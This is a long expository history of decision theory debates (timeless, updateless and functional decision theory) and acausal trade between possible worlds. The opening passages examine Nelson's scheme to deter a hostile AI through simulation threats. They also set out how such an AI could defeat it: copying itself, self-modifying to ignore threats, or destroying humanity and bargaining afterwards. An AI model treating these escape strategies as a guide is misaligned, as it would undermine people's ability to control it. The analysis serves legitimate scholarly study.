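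The same critic objected that nobody can promise to simulate every possible hostile AI. The reply was that a random sample would be enough if it roughly matched the AIs that people might really have built. The critic still thought there were too many possible AIs for this to work. One might want large Mersenne primes, another the digits of π, and others any of the constants that interest individual mathematicians, so each should think it very unlikely that anyone had simulated it in particular.

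An AI with an obscure goal is unlikely to be in the sample, but people were equally unlikely to build it in the first place, so the two small probabilities cancel. Suppose a friendly AI arrives with probability *f* and a hostile one with probability *h*. The friendly AI runs *k* simulations of hostile AIs, picking each kind in proportion to its chance of really being built. If a hostile AI thinks it is equally likely to be any of the instances with its experiences, it should put its probability of being in a simulation at *kf*/(*kf* + *h*), however many kinds there are. Even if *f* is a hundredth of *h* and there is only one simulation, that is about 1 per cent, or ten times what Nelson's payoffs require. Getting the proportions right is harder, and this became an issue in a 2024 dispute.

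A hostile AI could also try to improve its odds. If it takes over and runs thousands of copies of itself, most of the AIs with its experiences will be in the future it controls. Nelson listed this danger in December 2007 for an AI that uses something like evidential decision theory, because it could treat its decision to make copies as evidence that it was safe.

### Would it care?

The critic's other example was a paperclip maximiser that places no value on simulated paperclips. Such an AI would reason that if it is real, it can safely destroy humanity, and if it is in a simulation, nothing it does will change the number of real paperclips. The commenter who had suggested sampling conceded the point and added the condition that the AI's goal must be satiable, meaning that some finite achievement, such as completing a calculation, would fully satisfy it.

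That condition isn't quite right. An AI that wanted exactly one real paperclip would be satiable but would still have no use for a simulated one. The friendly AI could, however, make it a real paperclip outside the simulation. It could reward a maximiser in the same way, but a maximiser always wants more, and humanity will give up only so much. Nelson's 2012 list includes this problem. If an AI values every share of the cosmos equally and even a small favour to humanity carries some minimum loss or risk, humanity may be unable to offer enough.

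Another commenter responded to a threat of torture in a simulation with "Bring on the torture!" On this view, the original and the copy are on the same side, and the copy should accept its punishment so that the original can win in the world that matters. Someone else tried to put this in numbers, using an agent with an even chance of being in a simulation. If the agent gives in, it loses 10 if it is real and gains 10 if it is simulated. If it refuses, it gains 50 if it is real and loses 100 if it is simulated. When both cases count equally, giving in is worth 0 on average and refusing is worth −25. When simulated outcomes count for only a thousandth as much, giving in is worth about −5 and refusing about 25. A third participant pointed out that Nelson's AI has no reason to apply this discount, because C is just as complete when a copy calculates it.

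An AI might instead make itself impossible to threaten. One commenter suggested that it would have an incentive to rewrite itself, before looking at the outside world, so that it couldn't understand such threats. A faithful copy would do the same, so it couldn't understand the friendly AI's threats either.

The reply was that the friendly AI might punish the copy anyway. Let *G* be the AI's chance of completing C if it spares the Earth, *B* its chance if it doesn't, and *n* the probability that it is real. An AI that ignores threats succeeds with probability *Bn*, so rewriting itself helps only if *Bn* is greater than *G*. If *B* is 0.99 and *G* is 0.95, the AI must be about 96 per cent sure that it is real. This is Nelson's original comparison, so self-modification gains the AI nothing against a simulator who never backs down. But a simulator who foresees that the threat will fail has little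 reason to run the simulation. Each side would therefore like to commit first, and the thread didn't establish which can.

Humanity's promise has the same weakness as that of Parfit's hitchhiker. By 2050 the people with a friendly AI are safe, and running the simulations won't make them safer. Nelson acknowledges in his 2012 list that they may no longer want to keep the promise, or may keep it in a trivial, convenient way. They may also decide that creating such minds is unethical or that one of the minds could escape. Turchin, who calls Nelson's proposal the most explicit of its kind, adds that a hostile AI may not believe that Nelson would have access to a friendly AI, or that anyone would ever build one.

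### From deterrence to trade

One participant in the 2010 thread thought that Nelson's original version did not quite make sense, but that a poster called norman noman and others on SL4 had reworked it into one that did. In the new version, friendly and hostile AIs in many possible worlds all simulate one another and cooperate. Deterrence is no longer one-sided, and nobody gains by moving first. The participant was unsure whether the world really works this way.

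Although Nelson spoke of punishment, his proposal is an offer to a hostile AI that cares about both futures, because such an AI can't end up worse off than if he had said nothing. Without any arrangement, the AI completes C in the future it controls, and nobody pursues C in the other. If it would spare humanity, it does slightly worse in its own future, but C also gets done in the other one. If it wouldn't, the outcome is the same as with no arrangement. A policy of ignoring threats therefore gives such an AI no reason to refuse.

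The commenter who had welcomed the torture described a bargain in which a hostile AI that has won in one Everett branch spares the humans there, accepting a slightly worse result. In return, the humans who won in other branches run its calculation for it. The commenter was sceptical because this would work only for an AI with a very particular sort of goal, and because humanity might end up spending all its resources on simulating disasters that never happened. The spending limit in Nelson's Open Promise would prevent that, but it also limits how much humanity can get in return. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, drew on Nelson's idea in his argument that possible worlds can trade.

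As the same commenter noticed, the AI no longer has to wonder whether it is real. Instead, it needs good reason to believe that humans in other branches will reward it, and it has to care about branches it can never reach. The friendly AI still needs simulations, or some other way of predicting the hostile AI, to know whom to reward. But the change also removes a causal decision theorist's reason for going along with Nelson's proposal. An AI that is certain it is real, and chooses by causal effects alone, will keep the whole Earth for itself, because nothing it does can affect what happens in another branch.

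## Decision algorithms: timeless and updateless decision theory, 2009 to 2012

An AI that knows it can't affect another branch needs some other reason to care how its choice bears on that branch. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, published in March, Nesov (2009) put a person in much the same position. Omega, the forum's usual name for an honest and very reliable predictor, appears and says that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails. It asks the person for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have paid the person $10,000, but only if they would have handed over the $100 on tails. Omega will never return, and the person gains nothing by paying.

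Before the toss, however, someone who will pay has an even chance of losing $100 or winning $10,000, which is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, or $4,950, on average. Someone who will refuse gets nothing either way. The policy of paying is therefore better than the policy of refusing, even though the act of paying only costs money once the coin has landed.

Nesov ruled out two easy solutions. Nobody can sign a contract beforehand, because Omega reveals the game only after the toss. The payer also can't rely on Everett branches where the coin came up heads, because Nesov stipulated that it comes up tails in nearly all of them.

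In Newcomb's problem the agent doesn't know what is in the opaque box, so an evidential theorist can treat taking one box as good news. Here the agent already knows that she lost the toss, and paying is evidence only that she will be $100 poorer, so she refuses under both EDT and CDT. According to LessWrong's wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory*, an evidential theorist would agree to pay if asked at any point before learning the result, but a causal theorist would agree only if asked before Omega had examined her, since a later promise couldn't influence the prediction. Either might still pay after the toss if she suspected that she was the simulation Omega uses to make its prediction. Nelson's deterrent relied on the same doubt.

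Readers tested the case with variations. In one, a neighbour, Bob, buys a $100 lottery ticket for an absent friend when only two tickets remain and one will win $10,000. He picks the wrong one and asks his friend for the $100. One reader thought the friend owed him the money. Others answered that friendship gives a reason to repay Bob that doesn't apply to Omega, and that Bob might have handed over the winnings even if his friend would have refused to cover a loss.

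Another reader invented No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose a person will meet one of the two, and the chance that it is No-mega is *p*. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 33 per cent. The right policy therefore depends on which predictors one thought likely beforehand, though this doesn't refute the argument for paying. Acausal traders face the same problem with partners they will never meet.

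The puzzle may not have been entirely new. A commenter pointed out that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a similar case by someone named Korff in 2007. But LessWrong's decision theorists set out to solve Nesov's version.

### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky already had a theory that avoided some of the weaknesses of EDT and CDT. His one-sentence version in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* is to "choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". Copies and simulations of the agent may be running the same computation, and the agent should choose as though it controlled what they do too.

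Yudkowsky explained the idea with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Someone who knows exactly how both machines are built may still not know the answer. If she then learns that the one on Mars shows 56,088, she will conclude that the one on Venus does too, before any signal could have travelled between them. In a standard causal diagram, knowing exactly how both machines started out should make her expectations about them independent. They remain correlated because both displays depend on the result of the multiplication, which she didn't know. Yudkowsky therefore added the results of computations to the diagram, as if they were causes.

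An agent's own decision is also the result of a computation. Under *timeless decision theory* (TDT), the agent considers each result its computation could have, works out everything that would follow, including a twin's choice or a predictor's forecast, and picks the result with the best consequences. It therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with its twin.

This also partly supplies the rule Drescher lacked for telling Carl's kindness from the weather. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, illustrate it with a well-known puzzle about a lesion that makes people love smoking. Of those with the lesion, 99 per cent get cancer, compared with 1 per cent of other people. Smoking itself is harmless and worth the equivalent of $1,000, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. On the usual reading, an evidential theorist won't smoke, because smoking would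 be a sign of the lesion. A timeless agent smokes, because the lesion doesn't calculate or predict anyone's decision. By the same test, Ann should count Carl's kindness if it results from the reasoning she is going through herself, but not rain that merely happens to accompany it.

Abram Demski disputes that EDT fails here. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, he argued that EDT and CDT both lead to smoking, and that cases where the two differ are harder to find than people realise.

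Yudkowsky estimated that his theory solved 95 per cent of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature. The gaps he listed included computations that are only loosely correlated and computations that reason about others without simulating them exactly. One would expect these same relations between two civilisations with different histories and goals.

Nesov's puzzle exposed another gap in timeless decision theory. A timeless agent still learns from what it sees in the usual way. Once Omega says that the coin came up tails, the agent considers only worlds where it did. Paying loses $100 in all of them, so the agent refuses, which Demski counts as a mistake. LessWrong's older wiki page *Counterfactual mugging* describes the theory's answer as undefined, though Yudkowsky had argued for paying if Omega kept coming back. In his summary, Yudkowsky wrote that Nesov and Dai might have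 solved one of his open problems with an "updateless" theory.

A reader of the summary found a further difficulty. Someone submits an AI to play a prisoner's dilemma against AIs that follow TDT. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets nothing. Each TDT AI assigns equal probability to facing another TDT AI or the submitted one. If the submitted AI follows CDT, it will defect. A TDT AI then expects 2.5 from cooperating, since there is a one-in-two chance that its opponent will cooperate too, and only 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. The submitted CDT AI therefore gets 6, whereas a submitted TDT AI would have got 5, so even someone who believes in TDT should submit an AI that follows CDT.

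Yudkowsky replied that his theory was meant for simpler problems, in which the other party responds only to what one does. He also wondered whether the timeless AIs might defect against everyone if somebody submitted a causal player, to discourage such submissions. The AIs and the designer would then each have to choose a policy in light of the other's, and Yudkowsky called the question of who goes first in such "timeless negotiations" an open problem. In the same reply, he suggested that AI designers in distant parts of reality were probably discussing this issue with the same logic, so that their decisions were correlated with those of people on Earth.

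### Updateless decision theory

Yudkowsky's summary followed Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), written earlier that August. Dai saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish soon, and combined ideas from the forum with some of his own. The result became known as *updateless decision theory* (UDT).

Dai asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to an input, X, which contains all its memories and sensor data. It has to return an output, Y. To choose well, it must work out what would happen if S, given X, returned Y rather than something else.

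The first consequences are purely computational. Any program that calls S with input X will receive Y, which may change how the rest of the program runs. The choice also affects programs that never call S but contain another routine that always gives the same output as S. An exact copy of the AI contains such a routine, and so does a perfect predictor's model of the AI.

Dai then treated a whole universe as a program with S somewhere inside it. The AI can't be certain which universe it is in, so it comes with a list of all the programs it cares about, P1, P2 and so on. Let E1 be one complete history of how P1 might run, E2 one of how P2 might run, and so on. A utility function, U, assigns a value to each combination of histories. For every possible output Y, the AI estimates P_Y, the probability of each combination if S were to return Y on input X. It then returns the Y that gives the largest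 value of

Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩),

where the sum covers all combinations of histories.

This resembles ordinary expected utility, except that Dai left out a step. An ordinary agent would first use X to discard the worlds that don't fit what it has seen and raise the probabilities of the rest, while Dai's agent keeps them all at their original probabilities. If a program never calls S with X and doesn't depend on the result in any other way, it adds the same amount to the sum whatever Y is, so the agent can ignore it. But if anything in a program does depend on the result, the program still counts, even when X shows that the agent isn't in it.

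Nesov's puzzle depends on this difference. In Dai's version, the AI starts with $100, and each outcome of the toss has a weight of one half.

| Policy after a lost toss | Balance if the toss is lost | Balance if the toss is won | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| **Refuse** | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An agent that discards the other world after losing the toss considers only the column for a lost toss, and keeps its $100. Dai's agent compares the averages, and pays if its output makes a large enough difference to Omega's prediction. When the two worlds have equal weight, giving up an amount *c* in one for a gain of *g* in the other is worthwhile if it raises the chance of the gain by more than *c*/*g*. With $100 and $10,000, any increase above one percentage point is enough.

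UDT therefore supplies a motive that trade between worlds needs. An agent can know that it lives in one world and still have reason to make a sacrifice there for the sake of another, provided that it cares what happens in the other world and that something there depends on its decision. Omega meets the second condition by stipulation and wants nothing for itself. In a trade, Omega's place would be taken by an agent that provides the benefit in exchange for something it wants done in the first agent's world. Forum writers soon began to argue that agents in different possible worlds could trade in this way.

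Despite its name, an updateless agent still takes evidence into account, as Dai showed with an urn containing five red and five white balls. Before each draw, an AI states the probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores better the more accurate it is. The best policy is to say one half at first, four ninths if the first ball was red, and so on through every possible sequence. An ordinary agent would reach the same probabilities by updating. The updateless agent reaches them by working out which answer after each sequence would produce the best average score.

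*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, May 2010) reduced the theory to a single instruction, to choose the strategy with the highest expected utility before taking any observations into account. It used the example of Parfit's hitchhiker, in which being left in the desert is worth 0, a ride home is worth 10 and paying the driver costs 1. If the hitchhiker decides once he is home, he keeps his money because 10 is more than 9. If he compares whole strategies instead, paying is worth 9 and not paying is worth 0, because the driver would have left him in the desert.

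AlephNeil also explained why this might be rational, by replacing Omega's prediction with a second copy of the player, who receives the same request and can't tell how the coin landed. Saying yes costs one copy $100 and wins the other $10,000. Few people would find that choice puzzling, and AlephNeil thought it was the same as the original one. The equivalence rests on contentious philosophical views, including that there is no persisting personal identity and that every outcome of a random event really happens in some parallel universe. Someone who thinks only the actual toss is real has much less reason to treat the two games alike.

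Dai went beyond parallel universes and suggested that, by default, a decision theory should allow for the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure physically exists. This is close to the "ultimate ensemble" of everything-list. An AI built on this assumption would have preferences about all of mathematics and would try to improve the parts that depended on its decisions.

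### Two copies that must differ

In February 2010, Dai found a mistake in his theory. It shows up in a thought experiment where Omega copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each must choose A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, they get $10 each, and if they choose alike, they get nothing.

Under the original theory, the copy that sees "1" considers what each of its possible outputs implies about the copy that sees "2". If choosing A implies that the other copy chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that it chooses B, and both outputs seem to be worth nothing. If choosing A instead implies that the other copy chooses B, then both outputs seem to be worth $10, so the copy might as well pick A. But the other copy reasons the same way and also picks A, so they get nothing.

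Dai's remedy was to have the agent set its input aside at first and choose a complete mapping from inputs to outputs.

| Output on seeing "1" | Output on seeing "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two mappings are equally good, but both copies run the same code and so break the tie in the same way. Each then looks up its own number and acts on it. Hofstadter's answer to a similar problem in his lottery was to roll dice. Dai's copies do better by using their numbers than by tossing coins, which would earn them $5 each on average because their choices would match half the time.

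The revised theory became known as UDT 1.1. LessWrong's wiki gives another case in which the two versions can choose differently. An agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if it would have chosen differently on the other result. Under the original theory, the agent might choose $10 if it expected that it would have chosen $10 on the other result. Under UDT 1.1, it chooses for both results at once, so it always takes $20.

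The correction works because the copies have the same code and preferences. Dai saw a much larger problem with agents that differ in both. There is no single mapping for them all to pick, and each may rank the possible outcomes differently. He had hoped that agents would reach a good and fair outcome just by pursuing their own goals and accounting for the logical links between their decisions. But those links couldn't guarantee even that an agent would coordinate with its own copy, so he now suspected that this hope was misplaced and that somebody would have to specify a fair way to merge preferences. One reader admitted having no idea how to deal with differing preferences, and thought differing code was difficult enough. If Omega labelled the agents with a spade and a club instead of numbers, two unrelated programs might not put the labels in the same order.

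AlephNeil's explainer described UDT as a theory for a single player, who treats everyone else as machines and must work out their behaviour from their code. The theory can therefore give an agent a reason to sacrifice something for a benefit in another world, but it doesn't determine what terms two agents should agree on.

### Mathematical intuition and the agent that knows too much

All of this depends on P_Y, which Dai had no method for calculating. To evaluate an output, the AI has to know what would follow mathematically if S returned it, and no AI can work out every consequence of a piece of mathematics. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, because it treats all mathematical truths as certain, including the product of 123 and 456. Dai assumed that the AI had a "mathematical intuition" subroutine that would supply reasonable probabilities. He called logical uncertainty an open problem,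 and his use of expected utility to handle it was also a placeholder.

The theory's answers depend heavily on this assumption. In the counterfactual mugging, the AI pays only because its mathematical intuition subroutine calculates that returning "pay" makes Omega much more likely to have predicted payment. If the subroutine did not connect the two, the AI would refuse, just as a causal theorist would. LessWrong's wiki still describes logical uncertainty as not properly formalised. Another open problem Dai listed was how to translate what people care about in the physical world into preferences about programs.

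Drescher's case of April 2010 shows that even a perfect grasp of the mathematics can harm an agent. It is a Newcomb problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor, so the predictor can't simulate the agent in detail and relies on a general understanding of how it makes decisions. The agent simulates the predictor and learns what is in the opaque box. It regards the contents as settled and takes both boxes, because that yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. The predictor foresaw this reasoning and left the box empty. An agent unable to run the simulation might have won $1,000,000.

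Dai's agent rules out possibilities because of what it calculates, even though it doesn't discard worlds because of what it observes. In a trade, such a calculation could leave the agent much worse off. In one game that LessWrong users discussed, two players each write down a sum of money, and each gets what they wrote unless the total is more than $10, in which case both get nothing. Two superintelligent AIs might settle on $5 each. But a human who knows that a superintelligent opponent will predict her move can write $9. Once the AI has calculated this, the most it can get is $1.

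*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) gives two mathematical versions of Drescher's case. In both, the agent and the predictor search for proofs about what the other will do. One uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The other has less computing power but uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. If the agent uses ZFC, it can prove that the predictor will fill the box if and only if the agent takes one box, so it takes one and gets $1,000,000. If they swap systems, the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. An agent can therefore anticipate its predictor and still do well, provided it can prove that the predictor's reasoning is reliable. A commenter noted that the agent in the unsuccessful version can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so taking both boxes might be a sensible response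 to what it knows.

### Functional decision theory and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares introduced *functional decision theory* (FDT) in 2017 as a general name for this family of theories. According to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, FDT can be updateless or not, and the version that updates is basically TDT. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Two systems that compute the same function *subjunctively depend* on it, even if neither influences the other. Yudkowsky and Soares named Drescher's book, Dai's 2009 post and Yudkowsky's own earlier work among the sources of similar ideas.

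They also tried to show that one-boxers needn't be irrational by causal standards. Before the predictor makes its prediction, a causal theorist would gladly bind herself to take one box, but she would decline to bind herself never to smoke, because that can't remove a lesion. So predictors and lesions do differ, though the difference doesn't matter to her after the prediction.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed the paper, published his objections in 2018 as *On Functional Decision Theory*. In one of his cases, a person can avoid ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. An FDT agent refuses, because blackmailers who foresee a refusal usually make no threat. Schwarz called this insane because the person is already being blackmailed and can no longer prevent it. He conceded that neither side could prove its view from neutral premises.

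Schwarz also doubted that FDT agents do better. Among people who are already facing the blackmailer, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. FDT agents do better only if one also counts the cases where they avoid being blackmailed. Schwarz accepted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average by that measure, but he didn't think it was the right test of a decision theory.

In another of his cases, even that measure doesn't help. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably never have existed, and he prefers a miserable life to none. So under FDT he should have children and be miserable, although his decision can't affect his own birth. A reader objected that if each father's choice is certain to match his son's, the story requires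 an endless line of fathers and contradicts itself. Schwarz replied that he had meant the link to be strong but not certain.

The objection most relevant to acausal trade concerns impossible suppositions. If the function really returns "refuse" for some input, then "it returns 'pay'" is a mathematical falsehood. Mathematicians reason from such falsehoods in proofs by contradiction, where anything can follow. If suppositions about FDT work the same way, supposing that it leads to taking both boxes implies that the opaque box is empty and also that it contains a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no full account of how to reason from such suppositions. Eight years earlier, Dai's "mathematical intuition" had stood in for the missing account. Without one, the theory can't show how strongly a choice made here is linked to a stranger's choice in another world, and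 the value of any trade depends on that link.

Schwarz would make agents cooperate by changing what they want. A causal agent who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own will stay silent, and one with enough pride will defy a blackmailer. That may be good advice for ordinary life, but it would produce charity rather than acausal trade, because an agent that valued paperclips for a distant paperclip maximiser's sake would make them whether or not it got anything back.

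Causal theorists have continued to refine their position. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) describes Newcomb problems that people could stage today, where the predictor relies on statistical patterns and is right often enough for EDT to favour taking one box. He thinks a rational person would take both. He argues that an almost perfect predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts, and that someone who might be that simulation should take one box even by causal reasoning. He would still defect in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. By Neal's reasoning, a causal theorist could cooperate with a partner who might be simulating her at that moment, but not with one who merely resembles her.

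In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied tries to reconcile the two sides by proposing that people in the LessWrong tradition stop presenting their view as an account of rational choice. Everyone agrees that binding oneself in advance can be beneficial, for example by committing never to give in to blackmail. So a person could make one general commitment now, to act in future as she would have wanted to bind herself to act. She would then behave like an FDT agent without having to believe that she can change the past or that paying Omega is rational.

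Schmied applies this to a case adapted from the philosopher William MacAskill. Someone must choose between two boxes. She can see that one contains a live bomb, and the other will cover her living room in glitter. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there, which it would do only if it expected her to choose the glitter. An FDT agent picks the bomb and burns to death. Schmied points out that, beforehand, she might have accepted a one in a trillion trillion chance of this death to save her hours of cleaning, and that a person of great integrity could keep to such a commitment. He thinks this makes the choice easier to understand, though he prefers the original LessWrong view.

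This is a good answer to the charge of insanity, but it gives less support to acausal trade. Schmied treats how one agent's choice bears on a similar agent's choice as a separate question, which commitment theory doesn't settle. A resolution never to pay blackmailers can work by ordinary causation, because a blackmailer may later find out what sort of person made it. Two civilisations that can never exchange a signal won't find out about each other's resolutions, however early they make them. So a causal theorist who sees the point of committing herself against blackmail still has no reason to commit herself to a partner she can never reach.

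## Forum arguments of 2009 and 2010 that possible worlds can trade

Before Dai published UDT in August 2009, he and Nesov discussed whether different possible worlds could trade in the comments on Dai's *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), posted on 7 June. A possible world here is any way things might have gone, whether or not it exists as an Everett branch.

If the discussion came first, the idea of such trade can't have grown out of UDT. In one comment Dai wrote that he was only just learning cooperative game theory, which studies groups that can make binding agreements. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, he posted an introduction to the subject on 16 July and UDT on 13 August, so the comment is almost certainly older than both. He also asked Nesov what kind of decision theory their problem would need, which suggests that he didn't have one yet.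 In 2012 he linked to the June post in a list of problems that had motivated UDT.

Who wrote what is fairly clear. Dai refers to the post as his own, other commenters credit the idea of trading worlds to "Vladimir", and in a later reply Nesov disagrees with something "Nesov_2009" wrote.

### From independence to trade

Dai's post was about the axiom of independence, one of the assumptions behind expected utility. Under the axiom, someone who prefers A to B must also prefer a gamble between A and a third thing, C, to a gamble between B and C at the same odds. In other words, what she wants if a coin lands heads shouldn't depend on what she would get if it landed tails. Dai found this reasonable when only one of the outcomes will be real, but he doubted it when a person is unsure which of several places in the world she occupies, because those places all exist and what happens in one can affect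 what she wants in another.

In his example, someone copies a sleeping woman, and the two wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A delivers one vaccine and button B another. Button C delivers the first vaccine to the original and the second to the copy. Both women want at least one of them to get a vaccine that works, so each should press C. But the value of a vaccine to either woman depends on which one the other gets.

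Nesov replied that this holds for every kind of uncertainty, "as possible worlds can trade with each other". He thought independence was an approximation, good enough for people who can't study worlds that never happened but not for minds that can. His counterfactual mugging is an example, because what the loser of the toss should do depends on what Omega would have done if she had won.

Many years later, Dai concluded that the vaccine example was more of an argument against CDT, which he had been assuming without question. If pressing C is evidence that the copy will press it too, then pressing C leads to one vaccine each rather than a gamble between the results of A and B. This doesn't affect Nesov's claim, which never relied on the vaccine example.

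### A single compromise

Dai saw that the claim had radical implications. He began with two agents in the same world who know each other's source code. Yudkowsky had argued that such agents ought to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and Dai thought they could do so by both adopting the same compromise between their preferences. He then considered two agents in different possible worlds that have each identified the other. He argued that each should adopt the common preferences because it expects the other to do the same. Repeating this step, or making one enormous trade, would leave all sufficiently intelligent and reflective agents in all possible worlds with the same preferences.

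Most of the difficulty is in the second step. Two programs in one world can read each other's code, but agents in different possible worlds must each work out what the other is like by reasoning alone. Dai assumes that they have managed this and then asks what they should do.

Nesov thought no agent needed to change what it wanted. Three cooperating agents can equally well be described as two, one of them a merger of two originals, or as one large agent. But he required any global arrangement to improve on whatever any smaller group could achieve by cooperating among themselves. Each agent's weight would depend on how much of the world it controlled.

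Dai recognised this as close to the *core* in cooperative game theory, the set of outcomes that no group of players can improve on by acting on their own. He used a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives them nothing, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player loses 1. Mutual cooperation is in the core, even though each player would do better by defecting against a cooperator. Dai explained this by splitting the game into two phases. Players can walk away from a proposed agreement in the first phase, but must carry it out in the second.

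Agents in different possible worlds have no first phase and no one to police the second, so the core can only describe agreements that would be worth having. The core may also be empty. For example, if any two of three agents could secure a prize, then however the three divide it, some pair gets at most two thirds and would do better without the third agent. In other cases the core contains many agreements, and the agents need a way to settle on the same one.

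Dai had raised related questions in 2008, in threads he started on the SL4 list called "trade or merge?" and "Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers". In the 2009 discussion he asked whether the rule for reaching a compromise had to be so fair or so obvious that everyone could agree to it without discussion, and whether Nesov could suggest one. Nesov had speculated that the rule might emerge from breaking each agent down into elementary preferences and pooling them all. He later disowned this view, complaining that it treated preference as a "magical substance".

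### The paperclip maximiser looks back

In his other reply to Dai, Nesov described the idea's best-known application. A paperclip maximiser might wipe out humanity and only afterwards work out what its decision theory implies. It would then realise that people could have built a friendly AI instead, and that this AI might have made some paperclips for a maximiser willing to help humanity in return. So it would set aside part of the future for humanity and restore people from whatever information had survived. Unlike the AI in Nelson's proposal, this maximiser knows that it isn't in a simulation.

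A user called orthonormal doubted this. There is a vast range of possible preferences, many of which conflict, and human values are a very small and complicated part of that range. Orthonormal asked why the maximiser would give human values any weight at all if it favours simple hypotheses.

Nesov answered that the deciding factor is roughly the probability that someone could have launched an AI with those preferences. Complicated values are no handicap, he argued, if people were seriously trying to build an AI that shared them. Humanity would get its share only to the extent that those efforts might have succeeded, since humans without an AI control nothing that the maximiser wants.

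Another reader objected that the maximiser could look further back, to a time when humanity might never have evolved, and human preferences would again be lost among all the others. Suppose that shortly before the launch there is a 10 per cent chance of a friendly AI and a 90 per cent chance of a maximiser, and that humans evolve in one history in a million. From the earlier vantage point, the chances are one in ten million and nine in ten million. Both shrink by the same factor because humans would have built either machine. But the maximiser could now also trade with the AIs of all the species that might have evolved instead, and they may have more to offer it.

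Nesov replied that the maximiser doesn't care about other agents' preferences for their own sake, only about whether those agents would help it. He thought most remote possibilities might be too vague for a maximiser to work out what anyone there wanted, so their preferences would average out to nothing in particular. A friendly AI from the same planet, with a shared history until very recently, would be much easier to make out. This is a plausible answer for minds that have trouble picturing distant possibilities, but it protects humanity's claim on the maximiser by limiting how far trade can extend, which leaves less room for Dai's single compromise among all possible agents.

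### Where the gains come from

One sceptic would have kept the $100 and saw nothing in the counterfactual mugging to suggest that possible worlds can trade. Nesov replied with a model of two worlds that split from a common past with equal probability. Agent A arises in one and agent B in the other. Each can produce either a small amount of what it values or a larger amount of what the other values. If the amounts are 1 and 3, the averages are as follows.

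| | World with A | World with B | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each serves itself** | 1 for A | 1 for B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Each serves the other** | 3 for B | 3 for A | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Judged from before the split, both do better if each serves the other. Ordinary trade is profitable for the same reason, since each side supplies what it can produce more cheaply.

A second reader objected that whatever A produces for B is useless, because B isn't there to use it. Nesov thought this confused value with a commodity. Trade requires that B care what happens in A's world, since otherwise A can't produce anything B values. If B does care, its absence makes no difference. He pointed out that people care what happens after they die, and would refuse a penny a day for life if it meant eternal torture for everyone else afterwards. The reader eventually accepted the argument, but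 with a vague feeling that Nesov had extended it beyond where its premise holds.

That feeling was reasonable, because the people who will be alive after someone's death will be real, whereas a world in which a coin landed the other way may exist nowhere. An agent who doesn't believe in Everett branches or something like them needs a reason to keep caring about a world after learning that it never came about.

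The first sceptic's better objection was that Nesov had merely spread a prisoner's dilemma over two worlds. Everyone already knew that both prisoners would gain by cooperating, but Nesov had given no mechanism that would make them cooperate. Nesov acknowledged that each agent must be able to tell, as Omega can, whether the other would keep the bargain. When another reader asked for a mathematical formulation with some non-trivial application, Nesov said that it was work in progress, and that he would already have written it up if he could state everything clearly.

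### Alice's coin

A later forum post, *The Mad Scientist Decision Problem*, presents what has become the standard example. Alice has two superintelligent AIs on her computer, a friendly one and a paperclip maximiser. They have different goals but identical decision procedures. She tosses a coin to decide which to run, and it comes up heads, so she starts the friendly AI. Some years later, it learns about the toss. The problem is whether it should now make paperclips for the sake of a maximiser that never ran.

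A commenter known as cousin_it proposed that the friendly AI turn 60 per cent of the universe into paperclips, in exchange for the paperclip maximiser leaving humanity 40 per cent if the coin had landed the other way. The maximiser values every paperclip equally, so a certain 60 per cent is better for it than an even chance of everything. Humans would also prefer a certain 40 per cent, because the first part of a universe meets their most important needs and each further part adds less.

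Suppose, for example, that humans value a share of the universe at the square root of that share, so that a quarter of the universe is worth half as much to them as all of it.

| | Paperclip maximiser's average | Humans' average |
|---|---|---|
| **No deal** | ½ × 1 = 0.5 | ½ × √1 = 0.5 |
| **60/40 split in both worlds** | 0.6 | √0.4 ≈ 0.63 |

Unlike in Nesov's model, neither AI is better than the other at making anything. The gain comes entirely from how differently the two sides value a larger share. One reader suspected that risk aversion was a flaw humans ought to remove from themselves. In reply, cousin_it described someone who needs a loaf of bread and would also like a circus ticket, each costing a dollar. She will starve without the bread, so she prefers a certain dollar to a 60 per cent chance of two. Her preference is not irrational, and she would not want to change it.

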